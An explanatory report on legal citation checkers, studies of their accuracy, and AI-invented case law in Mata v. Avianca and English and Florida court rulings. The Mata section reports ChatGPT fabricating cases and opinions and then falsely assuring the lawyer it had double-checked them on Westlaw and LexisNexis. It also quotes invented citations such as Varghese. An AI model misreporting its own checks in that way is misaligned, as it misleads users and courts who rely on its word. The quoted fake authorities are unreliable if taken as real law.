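| Yellow | Some or possible negative treatment | 23.2% | 20.3% |
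| Green | Positive treatment | 24.5% | – |
| Blue | Later courts have analysed the case | 47.6% | – |
| None | | 1.3% | 77.3% |

Under the Shepard's definitions, a case that a court has overruled only in part also gets a red signal, so describing red as "no longer good law" is too strong. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Citations Service* notes that courts rarely overrule a case on every point and often go on relying on the sound parts. The University of San Diego teaches its students to work out which point of law a red flag concerns, and not to use the case if a court has overturned it on the point they need.

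### Two cases that are hard to label

The Eleventh Circuit decided *Mulhall v. Advance Security* in 1994 and overruled part of it in 2003, in footnote 52 of *Manders v. Lee*. A federal trial court later reproduced a citation to footnote 8 on page 589 of *Mulhall*, with the words "overruled on other grounds". Lawyers and judges add this phrase to say that the overruling concerned a different point and that the one they are citing still stands.

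A citator should therefore collect *Manders*, find *Mulhall* in a footnote deep in the opinion, label the treatment as a partial overruling, and attach it to the right headnote. A lawyer who wanted to cite footnote 8 would see a serious warning, check the headnote and go ahead. In early 2015, both Shepard's and KeyCite instead showed *Mulhall* with a yellow signal. Both listed another decision's treatment of *Mulhall* as the most negative, which Shepard's labelled "criticized" and KeyCite labelled "declined to follow". Kirschenfeld judged both labels accurate for that decision. But the overruling was missing from the top of both lists, so a lawyer who wanted to rely on the overruled point got too mild a warning.

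A much simpler program, Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, found the overruling by searching opinions for the standard phrases that judges attach to citations, including "overruled on other grounds". It collected what judges had written without analyzing the law itself.

*Brandenburger v. Thompson* shows how a case can lose its authority without an express overruling. In that 1974 case, the Ninth Circuit relied on the "private attorney general" theory, which let courts award legal fees to people whose lawsuits enforced important public policies. The next year, in *Alyeska Pipeline*, the Supreme Court rejected that theory for the federal courts. A higher court can reject a theory without addressing every earlier case that used it. Because a citator starts from citations, it may then have no direct link to record.

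In *Clemons v. Runck*, an Ohio trial judge listed *Brandenburger* with four other cases that had accepted the theory, and then said that the Supreme Court had disapproved the theory. Shepard's labelled this "questioned by", which fits Shepard's definition of that label. KeyCite labelled it "disagreed with by", which Kirschenfeld counted as wrong because the judge was reporting the Supreme Court's disapproval rather than disagreeing with anyone. If no later judge had written such a list, a citator's editors would have had to notice themselves that *Brandenburger* depended on a theory the Supreme Court had rejected.

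### How often the labels are wrong

Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, tested the citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite in 2018. He took 357 pairs of cases, each made up of an older case and a later case that cites it, that at least one of the three citators had labelled as negative. He then read the opinions to decide how the later court had treated the older case. In a 2019 review for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, Kristina Niedringhaus reports that all three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs, or 15%. They agreed on the kind of negative treatment in about 11%.

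When citators disagree, it isn't clear which is wrong, since one may have flagged a case wrongly. Hellyer read the cases himself to decide. He excluded relationships on which reasonable lawyers could differ, and he accepted more than one label when more than one was defensible. By this standard, Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two-thirds. The answer a lawyer got when checking a weakened case would depend mainly on which citator the firm had bought.

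The sample cannot show how often citators are wrong about cases in general. The 85% disagreement applies only to relationships that at least one citator had flagged. Most citations are harmless, and the three presumably agree on those by leaving them unflagged. The study probably overstates the citators' accuracy, because it leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed. Suppose later courts had weakened 120 cases and the three citators together flagged 100 of them. A citator that labelled 67 correctly would score 67% in a study like Hellyer's, although it had caught only 56% of the weakened cases.

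A citator can miss a third of negative treatments and still be wrong in far fewer than a third of searches. In LexisNexis's comparisons, about 3% of cases had red signals. Suppose that 30 cases in 1,000 are no longer good law and a citator marks 20 of them red. Of the 980 cases without a red signal, ten are bad, or about 1%. A lawyer could use this citator for years without trouble. But relying on that low error rate in a dispute would be unwise, because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look for one of those ten cases.

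According to Jotwell, the later cases that citators omitted entirely were unpublished, which might matter less to lawyers. Most of the problems came from cases that a citator found but mislabelled. A lawyer who opens a mislabelled case can discover the mistake, but a lawyer with dozens of entries to get through may well skip one marked "distinguished". The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in Hellyer's data. Each citator mislabelled at least one of the four, and one citator mislabelled three.

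Hellyer found that such a mistake can cause mistakes in other entries. This is probably because the labels depend on one another. For example, "overruling recognized by" describes a later case that reports that another court overruled the earlier one. If the index records that the other court merely distinguished the earlier case, an editor who relies on the index will find no overruling for the later case to recognise.

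Kirschenfeld had found similar weaknesses in a smaller study. He began with 116 cases that Bad Law Bot had identified as negative but that had only a yellow flag on KeyCite. For 31 of them, Shepard's and KeyCite picked the same later case as the most negative, and for 17 of those 31 they described its effect in clearly different words. He read the 17 and judged the Shepard's description accurate in 11 and the KeyCite description accurate in nine. The selection method favored hard cases, one person did the judging, and he had to write the KeyCite definitions himself. The paper also won a student prize in a competition that LexisNexis ran jointly with the law librarians' association. A difference of two cases in 17 is too small to favor either product, but the inaccurate descriptions are fair evidence that neither company's labels can replace reading the later case.

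### What the publishers say

Hellyer showed his results to all three companies before publication and answered some of their criticisms in his article. The companies had also replied in print to an earlier comparison, which William Taylor published in 2000. LexisNexis has run its own comparison every year since 2021.

These comparisons count signals and do not check whether the signals are right. In LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite*, Shepard's offered some analysis for 96.2% of 1,000 insurance and construction cases, and KeyCite did for 17.9%. Most of that gap comes from Shepard's green and blue signals, which have no equivalent flag in KeyCite. A blue signal can save a lawyer time, but it isn't evidence that Shepard's catches more bad law.

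The red signals are more relevant, and Shepard's and KeyCite assigned them at similar rates, 3.2% and 3.5% in that comparison and 2.6% and 2.4% in the one from 2026. LexisNexis concludes from this that both identify reversed and overruled cases at nearly identical rates. But similar totals can come from different cases. In 2026 Shepard's marked 26 cases red and KeyCite marked 24, and those counts don't show how many cases were on both lists. Hellyer's results suggest checking the overlap before taking reassurance from the totals.

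For NJLLA's *Three citators*, an undated test from the New Jersey law librarians' association, a librarian searched New Jersey opinions for the phrase "we disapprove" and listed 30 cases that a later court had at least partly disapproved. Shepard's had flagged 29 of them. This design is better than Hellyer's because the list came from the courts' own words rather than from any citator, so it could reveal a treatment that all the citators had missed. But the list contains only explicit disapprovals, which are the easiest to find, so Shepard's would probably do worse on cases like *Brandenburger*. The librarian also found odd failures in BCite. It gave one case a negative rating because a later decision had recognised an overruling, but it did not list the overruling decision.

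### Can a language model do the labelling?

Hellyer shared his annotations with other researchers, and *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, May 2026) used them to test language models. Demir and Canbaz started with the 329 relationships that Hellyer had not marked as ambiguous and kept the 239 for which they could download the later opinion. Each model had to classify how the later court had treated the earlier case. One version of the task used 16 detailed labels like those of the commercial citators, and the other merged them into five: invalidated, criticised or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, and neutral. If Hellyer had accepted more than one label, any of them counted as correct.

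Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1% correct, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best on the fine ones, with 67.7%. Both achieved these scores without worked examples in the prompt. Adding three examples lowered scores more often than it raised them.

"Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 relationships, so a program that always gave this answer would score 65%. On the fine labels, always answering "distinguished by" would score about 55%. The best models scored 12 to 14 percentage points above these baselines.

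The models were weaker on the rare labels, which include the ones lawyers most need. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 21 of the 30 relationships involving a case that a court had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated. It also labelled about 15 relationships neutral, but only five of them were, so a citator built on its answers would have shown no warning for the other ten. GPT-5-mini identified neither of the two reversals and none of the nine cases that a court had "questioned".

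Demir and Canbaz argue that plain accuracy doesn't show how serious a mistake is. They rank the broad labels from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measure how far each answer lands from the right one. Calling an overruled case neutral is a four-point error, while confusing criticism with distinction is a one-point error. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 points on average. This is better than counting every error equally, but the measure still gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed overruling, which can lose the case when a false alarm would only have taken a lawyer some reading time.

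Some of the models' errors are debatable. In one, the later court complained that a rule from *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The model answered "criticised" and the answer key had "not followed", but both are true. In another, the model misread the decision. The court had corrected a claimant who read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly, and the model concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself.

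The two best scores look close to those of Shepard's and KeyCite, which got about two-thirds of Hellyer's negative relationships right, but the tasks were different. The citators had to find the later case among everything the courts published, while the models received it along with the name of the older case to look for. How much help the models had is unclear, because the paper describes their input in one place as only the paragraphs discussing the older case and in another as the whole opinion, which averaged more than 7,000 tokens. If they received only the paragraphs, the relevant passages had already been found for them.

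The models also date from 2025, and Demir and Canbaz chose them partly based on the research credits they had. Newer models would probably do better, but it is hard to guess by how much, because some of the remaining errors come from labels that lawyers disagree on.

At least one company has built a citator without human editors. LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) reports that Paxton, a legal AI company, claimed 94% accuracy on 2,400 test examples. The test covered only whether a court had overturned or upheld a case. It didn't cover the harder task of recognizing when a court had criticized, distinguished or partly overruled one.

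### Who owns the headnotes

Anyone may copy the text of an American judicial opinion, but the headnotes, labels and signals around it are the publisher's own work. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that built an AI search engine for legal research, to protect its headnotes.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that Ross asked to license Westlaw's content as training data and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought "Bulk Memos", sets of legal questions and answers that a company called LegalEase had written using Westlaw headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left most of the issues to a jury, then changed his mind. According to the ABA Journal, he held in February 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

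Ross appealed to the Third Circuit on two questions, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* reproduces. One was whether anybody can own a short quotation or paraphrase of a judge's holding. The other was whether fair use protects training on headnotes when the finished search engine never shows them to its users. Ross had a serious point on ownership, since a headnote must stay close to the judge's words to be a good guide to the case, and then it adds little of its own. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters replied that Ross could have built its product from the collection of opinions it already had, and that Ross had marketed the product as a cheaper replacement for Westlaw.

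The Third Circuit (2026) transcript shows that Ross's lawyer opened the 11 June 2026 hearing by arguing that the court's April decision in another copyright case, *ASTM v. UpCodes*, required it to reverse. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the court ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026, holding that its use of the headnotes was not fair use. According to the same article, the judges distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, so the larger question of training chatbots on copyrighted text remains open.

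Bibas's decision and the Third Circuit's make it risky for anyone building a new citator to train a competing search tool on Westlaw's headnotes without a licence. A company can still read the opinions and label the treatments itself, but that is expensive, and the publishers have more than a century's head start. Demir and Canbaz, working without a publisher's archive, had only the few hundred labels that Hellyer gave them, and they lost 90 of the 329 relationships because they could not get the later opinions. Some of those opinions were missing from CourtListener's free collection, and others had only a LexisNexis number, which free services often cannot match to a case.

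## Mata v. Avianca and the invented cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and when the judge demanded copies, they filed opinions that ChatGPT had also invented. According to the Fifth Circuit, their case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was the first widely known incident of its kind in the American federal courts. A few minutes in a law library would have shown that the decisions did not exist. The judge attached one of the invented opinions to his order as an example, and Westlaw and Lexis briefly published that opinion as ordinary text with working links.

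### What the lawyers asked for

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, as Willison notes in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. An American bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company, so Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's filing had also paused the two-year limit.

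In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the trial judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), reconstructed what they did next. Steven Schwartz did the research. By his own account he had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal cases. He said in a sworn declaration that he had thought ChatGPT was a very sophisticated search engine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes the declaration at length.

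Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy", where "tolled" means paused. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country, then said that bankruptcy did pause the time limit, but cited no cases. Without first asking whether any supporting cases existed, he told it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced some each time.

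Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing under penalty of perjury on 1 March. LoDuca checked the draft for "flow" and major grammatical errors but read none of the cases. The filing relied most heavily on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly a 2019 Eleventh Circuit decision on this point.

### Nobody can find the cases

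Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers named seven decisions they could not locate and said the few they had found did not support the points Schwartz cited them for. Castel also searched without success, and on 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, when in fact he was in the office and Schwartz was away.

Schwartz got two of the nine cases from Fastcase and could not find a third, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. He asked ChatGPT for the other six, and it wrote partial opinions for them. LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, and filed it with the opinions on 25 April.

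The invented opinions had docket numbers, pages of legal analysis and the names of real judges. But the *Varghese* opinion begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into Anish Varghese's claim that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. It breaks off without a conclusion, and Castel called its analysis "gibberish". *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as precedent. *Miller v. United Airlines* applies a treaty on international flights to a crash between Denver and Colorado Springs. LoDuca would have seen that something was wrong if he had read the first few paragraphs of *Varghese*.

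The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that no one named Varghese had been a party to a case there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010. A failed search of that system is much stronger evidence that a case doesn't exist than a failed search of Fastcase, because the court's system is meant to be complete.

Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* himself. His search correctly found nothing, but he explained the result away. His testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before the April one. He told Castel that he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." The citation ruled out the first explanation, because "F.3d" means the decision is printed in the Federal Reporter. An appeal would not have removed it from the volume either.

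### Which check catches which error

Castel listed what a reader would find at many of the false references. The table shows some of them alongside the six questions for a checker from the start of this report. The invented *Varghese* opinion cites *BDC 56*, *El Al* and *Rimstat*, and both that opinion and the lawyers' filing cite *Zicherman*.

| Citation | What a lookup finds | Question it fails |
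|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 | A page in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, and no *Varghese* in the Eleventh Circuit's records | 1: existence |
| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* | 1: existence |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 | A page in the middle of *Greenleaf v. Garlock* | 1: existence |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*; the real *Zicherman* is at 516 U.S. 217 | 2: name and reference |
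| *In re BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 | *In re 652 West 160th*; the real *BDC 56* is at 330 F.3d 111 | 2: name and reference |
| *El Al v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | The right case, without the quoted words | 3: quotation |
| *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 | The right case, about penalties for lawyers' misconduct and not about bankruptcy stays | 4: support |

A search by name alone would not have exposed the false citations for *Zicherman* and *BDC 56*, since real cases have those names. For both, ChatGPT gave the real case's volume number but the wrong series and page, which suggests that it had partly learned the true citations. The reporter page, docket number and Lexis number given for *Petersen* belong to three unrelated cases. A program could catch this kind of conflict without any legal analysis.

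Two of the invented state court decisions had only Westlaw numbers, which Schwartz could not look up from his desk, though he later admitted he could have used a bar association library. The lawyers' filing also cited some real decisions. Castel found that only one fully supported the point it was cited for and another supported it in part, which a checker could have discovered only by reading the cases.

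Asking whether *Varghese* was still good law would not have helped. The case did not exist, so no court had overruled it, and a checker who treats an empty list of negative treatments as a pass would have approved it. Asking the sixth question, whether the case binds this court, would at least have reduced its weight, because even a real Eleventh Circuit ruling is only persuasive in Manhattan. Of the invented cases, only *Miller*, supposedly from the Second Circuit, would have bound Castel if real.

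### Asking ChatGPT whether its cases were real

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion, claimed to have double-checked and said the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave the same assurance about the other cases. The AI Incident Database's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023) reproduces the exchange.

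ChatGPT had not searched either database. It predicted these answers just as it had predicted the citations, and a confident "yes" is a likely reply to a question about a normal-looking citation. Its earlier statements about the case, if they were still in the conversation, would have made a "yes" even more likely.

Suppose that a case is real with probability p before a lawyer asks the model whether it is real. Let a be the chance that the model answers "yes" about a real case, and b the chance that it answers "yes" about an invented one. After a "yes", the probability that the case is real is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). If a and b are equal, this equals p, so the lawyer has learned nothing. Opening volume 925 of the Federal Reporter is a good check because an invented case is very unlikely to be printed at the page cited, which makes b almost zero. A chatbot connected to a case database can run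 the same lookup, but then the evidence comes from the database, so the user should ask to see the result.

Asking ChatGPT for copies of the opinions could not confirm that the cases were real either, because it could write a fake opinion as easily as a fake citation. A copy is evidence that a case exists only if it comes from a source that would not have copies of invented cases.

### What the judge ordered

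Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. He objected that the lawyers had not checked what they filed, and even more that they had stood by it. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the error after Avianca's reply or his April orders. They admitted it on 25 May, after he had threatened LoDuca with sanctions.

Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could punish the lawyers only if they had acted in bad faith, not merely carelessly. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the March filing without any inquiry, swearing to the April affidavit with no basis, and lying about the vacation. Schwartz had known that he could not find *Varghese* but had not said so. He had also told the court that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, when it was the only source of his arguments. His accounts of when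 and why he had asked ChatGPT about *Varghese* conflicted. In May he implied that its assurances had misled him, but in June he claimed that they had confirmed his suspicions.

The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion, enclosing the order and the hearing transcript. Castel did not require an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". Above the Law reported that he did not refer the lawyers for discipline and that he dismissed Mata's suit.

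### The invented opinion enters the databases

The false citations had begun to spread before the sanctions order. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally included three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities, the list of sources a brief relies on. They caught and corrected the mistake.

Castel then attached the *Varghese* opinion to his order as an appendix, with a watermark telling readers not to cite or quote it as legal authority. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), by a librarian who was refreshing Westlaw and Lexis that night, both databases added the full text of the invented opinion despite the watermark. They also added links to the citations inside it, many of which were invented too.

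Within a few days both publishers had removed the text, added disclaimers and put the opinion back as an image. In Westlaw's 2025 printout of Castel's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the appendices are images on pages 467 to 475. A reader can still see what ChatGPT wrote, but a text search won't find it and the linking software can't add links to it. This protection is limited because programs can read text in images. The appendix pages in the court's own file are also images, so the publishers presumably converted them to text the first time.

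### Warnings and blocked links

The picture solved the problem only for the appendix. A judge who explains why a citation is false usually has to print it in the opinion, and publishers can't edit a court's words. By May 2026, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* had logged 1,455 decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material, so Westlaw and Lexis now have a routine for handling them.

Westlaw puts an editor's note near the top of a decision that contains suspected fake citations, usually within a day or two of adding the decision. The note warns of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" and says they are not attributable to the court. The citations stay in the text without links. Lexis had used a similar disclaimer since June 2023. In June 2026, it was replacing that disclaimer with a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked with a new Shepard's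 signal, a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark.

Unlike the red and yellow signals, the pink triangle warns about something quoted in the decision, which may itself be good law. *Mata* needs both kinds of marking. KeyCite gives it a yellow flag because a Wyoming court distinguished it in 2025, so the flag doesn't warn readers about the invented case, *Varghese*.

LexisNexis also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it. According to UNC Law Library, the explanations would cover a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding attributed to a real case. These match the first four questions for a checker closely. (A separate LexisNexis feature, Shepard's Verify Trust Markers, flags unverifiable citations in a lawyer's own draft, as LawNext's *LexisNexis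 Expands Lexis with Protégé* (2026) reports.)

Blocking the links may matter more than the notice. Both databases had sometimes linked an invented citation to the real case at the same volume and page, presumably because their software matched the numbers without checking the name. A reader who clicked on *Miller* could have been taken to *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, and the working link would have made the citation look valid. The new Lexis system is meant to quarantine suspect citations to prevent this, and UNC Law Library expected Westlaw to follow.

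Lexis and Westlaw don't mark the same decisions. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had its older disclaimer on 889 decisions and Westlaw had its note on 797, so at least 92 of those marked on Lexis had no note on Westlaw. The librarian's automatic alert for Westlaw's note stopped working when Westlaw reworded the note, and users couldn't search the text of the new Lexis notice at first. A fixed code on each decision would serve other software better than a sentence that an editor may rephrase.

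Both systems depend on somebody noticing that a case is invented. Christina Frohock, a law professor quoted by Cronkite News (2025), worries about invented cases that reach a court order undetected and influence a real dispute. A judge who is fooled writes nothing that would tell the publisher the citation is false, and the order then gives the invented case a court's endorsement.

The containment seems to have worked for *Varghese* itself. By June 2026 Shepard's listed 289 decisions citing *Mata*, and UNC Law Library found only one other court that had cited *Varghese*. That court, the Fifth Circuit, used it in *Fletcher* as an example of a nonexistent case.

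### Quoting a false source in order to condemn it

Castel's readers could tell that he was quoting *Varghese* to condemn it, because they read the appendix together with the order. Software often separates the two. A program that extracts citations collects names and numbers and may ignore the sentence around them. A retrieval system may give a language model only a few passages from a long document. Someone who asked such a system about bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention might well get a passage from *Varghese*, since ChatGPT wrote it to address that subject, without the finding that the case is fake, which could be thirty pages away.

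The AI Incident Database page has the same weakness. It quotes ChatGPT's answer that *Varghese* "is a real case" to show that the answer was false. Without the rest of the page, the quoted answer clearly states that the case exists and gives a full citation for it.

A warning in a document may not stop software from repeating its false claims, even when the software has the full text. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and posted papers about it under a fictional author's name. Mind Matters, quoting a news report from April 2026, describes an acknowledgement to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" and a statement that "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, major AI systems were describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* treats this as a danger to people who ask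 chatbots for health advice. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she had expected the papers not to get into language models at all, and noticed that the models had picked up even her blog posts.

Bixonimania was a deliberate trap, while Castel was documenting a fraud on his court, but both documents contained a warning, and software passed on their content without it. Westlaw and Lexis could repair their copies of *Mata* in days because each controls its own database, but they can't change copies elsewhere on the web. An AI developer who wants similar protection would need to store the warning with every passage that quotes the false source, so that a model never receives the passage without it.

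## Court rules that make a signer answer for citations

Publishers can flag an invented case once it is in their databases. Courts mostly try to keep such cases out of filings by holding the signer responsible for the citations. In June 2025, England's High Court explained how far that responsibility goes, and in May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court wrote it into the state's signature rule. The continuing worldwide rise in known incidents is weaker evidence against the rules than it seems.

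### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) covers two cases that other judges had referred to the court. The first is the housing claim with the invented El Gendi decision. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, had instructed a barrister who was still in training. On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find five of the cases she had cited. The law centre asked her for copies that day and again later. A month later she drafted a reply to the solicitor, in which she called the false citations "cosmetic errors", offered to correct them before the hearing, and denied that the council was entitled to any further explanation. The law centre changed "I" to "we" and sent it.

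The council asked for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay the costs their misconduct caused. By the hearing in April, the council had housed the man, so only the citations were still in dispute. The barrister told Mr Justice Ritchie that she had dragged El Gendi into the document from a list of cases she kept. He did not believe her, because she could not have found a non-existent case through research. He ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and had the matter referred to their regulators.

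In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. He did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it in a witness statement without checking it. An assistant to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge, checked 45 citations in the papers. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to Dias herself, and many of the real ones did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point.

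Both cases reached the High Court under its *Hamid* jurisdiction, the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. The power is named after a 2012 decision, and the judges needed no special rule about AI to use it. They held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The judges listed the government's database of legislation, the National Archives database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they do when they rely on a trainee's work.

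Asking an AI tool to be careful does not satisfy this duty. Earlier in 2025, a tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the risk by telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court disagreed that this would materially reduce the risk.

Even judges writing about false citations can misreport a real case. The appendix to the judgment says that in *Mata v. Avianca* the two lawyers and their firm each had to pay $5,000, but Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on all three together.

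### From a public rebuke to prison

The High Court listed what a judge can do about false citations. The more severe responses generally require proof of a more culpable state of mind.

| Response | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonition | Rarely enough by itself | – |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused unnecessary expense | The £2,000 orders in *Ayinde* |
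| Striking out | The filing abuses the court's process | *Bandla* (2025), in which a former solicitor cited 25 non-existent cases |
| Referral to a regulator | A likely breach of professional duties | The barrister in *Ayinde* and the solicitors in both cases |
| Contempt of court, up to two years in prison | The person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true | Neither case, although the barrister's met the threshold |
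| Referral to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as perverting the course of justice, which carries up to life in prison | A barrister jailed for 12 months |

The jailed barrister had deliberately arranged for someone else to put a fake authority before a court. He also lost his right to practise. The disciplinary decision dates from 2008, long before ChatGPT, so planting a false authority was already a serious crime. Generative AI has made it easy to cite a fake authority by accident, but carelessness is not enough for contempt.

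The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* escaped contempt proceedings because the judges accepted that he had not known the cases were false. They noted that an attempt to fool Dias with a false decision attributed to her was bound to fail. He had already reported himself to his regulator, and the court referred him as well. A barrister who had seen the papers and advised against the application was not referred, partly because he had not put the material before the court.

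The *Ayinde* barrister was in a worse position because she denied using AI. In a second statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she said she might have taken in AI-generated summaries from internet searches without realising what they were. She could not produce her list of cases because she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice. The judges thought she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement, either of which would be contempt.

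The judges still chose not to start contempt proceedings. She was very junior, her regulator would investigate, and a hearing against her alone could not examine how her chambers had trained and supervised her. They said this leniency "is not a precedent" and warned that at future hearings the court would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had made sure their lawyers knew the rules.

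It is even harder to prove what a person without a lawyer knew. In *Olsen* (2025), two people representing themselves relied on a summary of a Court of Appeal decision that did not exist. They said the summary came from their "extensive legal network". Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings, because a judge was unlikely to be sure that they had known the summary was fake.

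### A named lawyer or an AI declaration

Some courts require lawyers to declare that they used AI. The Civil Justice Council, which reviews English civil procedure, collects examples in its February 2026 interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. The federal trial courts in northern Texas require a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. One federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also requires filers to say which tool they used, how they used it, and for which passages, and to certify that every citation is accurate.

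The Council proposed a simpler rule for written arguments, under which a lawyer need not mention AI if the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The Council argued that so much legal software now includes AI that it may soon be hard to say when a lawyer has used it. It also worried that naming the tool could seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the tool. Both are good reasons. Declarations do help a judge decide which filings to check first, but they will no longer help once nearly every filing has one.

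Citation checks don't work on evidence, because nobody can look up what a witness would have said without the software. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, describes a criminal case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write.

The Council published its final report, with 15 recommendations, in October 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It kept its interim position on lawyers' written arguments. Ordinary witnesses would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Experts could use AI for the substance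 of their reports but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test the result. The Council decided against requiring parties to ask permission before using AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

These are recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to write the practice direction that puts them into effect. People without lawyers were outside the working group's remit, but the group asked the Council and the committee to urgently consider guidance for them.

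### What a Florida signature now represents

Several of Florida's judicial circuits had adopted their own orders requiring people to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, called these orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of duties. It replaced them with an amendment to rule 2.515, which covers signatures on court documents statewide. Since 15 June 2026, Florida courts may not impose AI disclosure or certification requirements of their own, though they may still warn people about the risks.

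Under the amended rule, anyone who signs and files a document represents four things:

1. The signer has read it.
2. As far as the signer knows and believes, it has a sound basis.
3. Its purpose is not to cause delay.
4. "The legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited."

The fourth promise is new and does not mention AI. A signer would break it by citing an invented case, whether the case came from a colleague's old brief or from ChatGPT.

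Only the second promise depends on what the signer knows or believes. Read literally, the fourth promise is false whenever a cited case does not exist, even if the signer believed it did. An English court considering contempt has to ask what the lawyer knew, whereas a Florida judge can begin by looking up the case. The signer's honesty can still affect the penalty, because under the rule a court "may" impose sanctions and must first give the signer notice and a chance to respond. Sanctions include a reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the case, and making the signer pay costs and the other side's legal fees.

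The rule applies equally to lawyers and to people representing themselves. A judge can impose most of the listed sanctions, such as striking a document or dismissing a claim, whether or not the person has a law licence.

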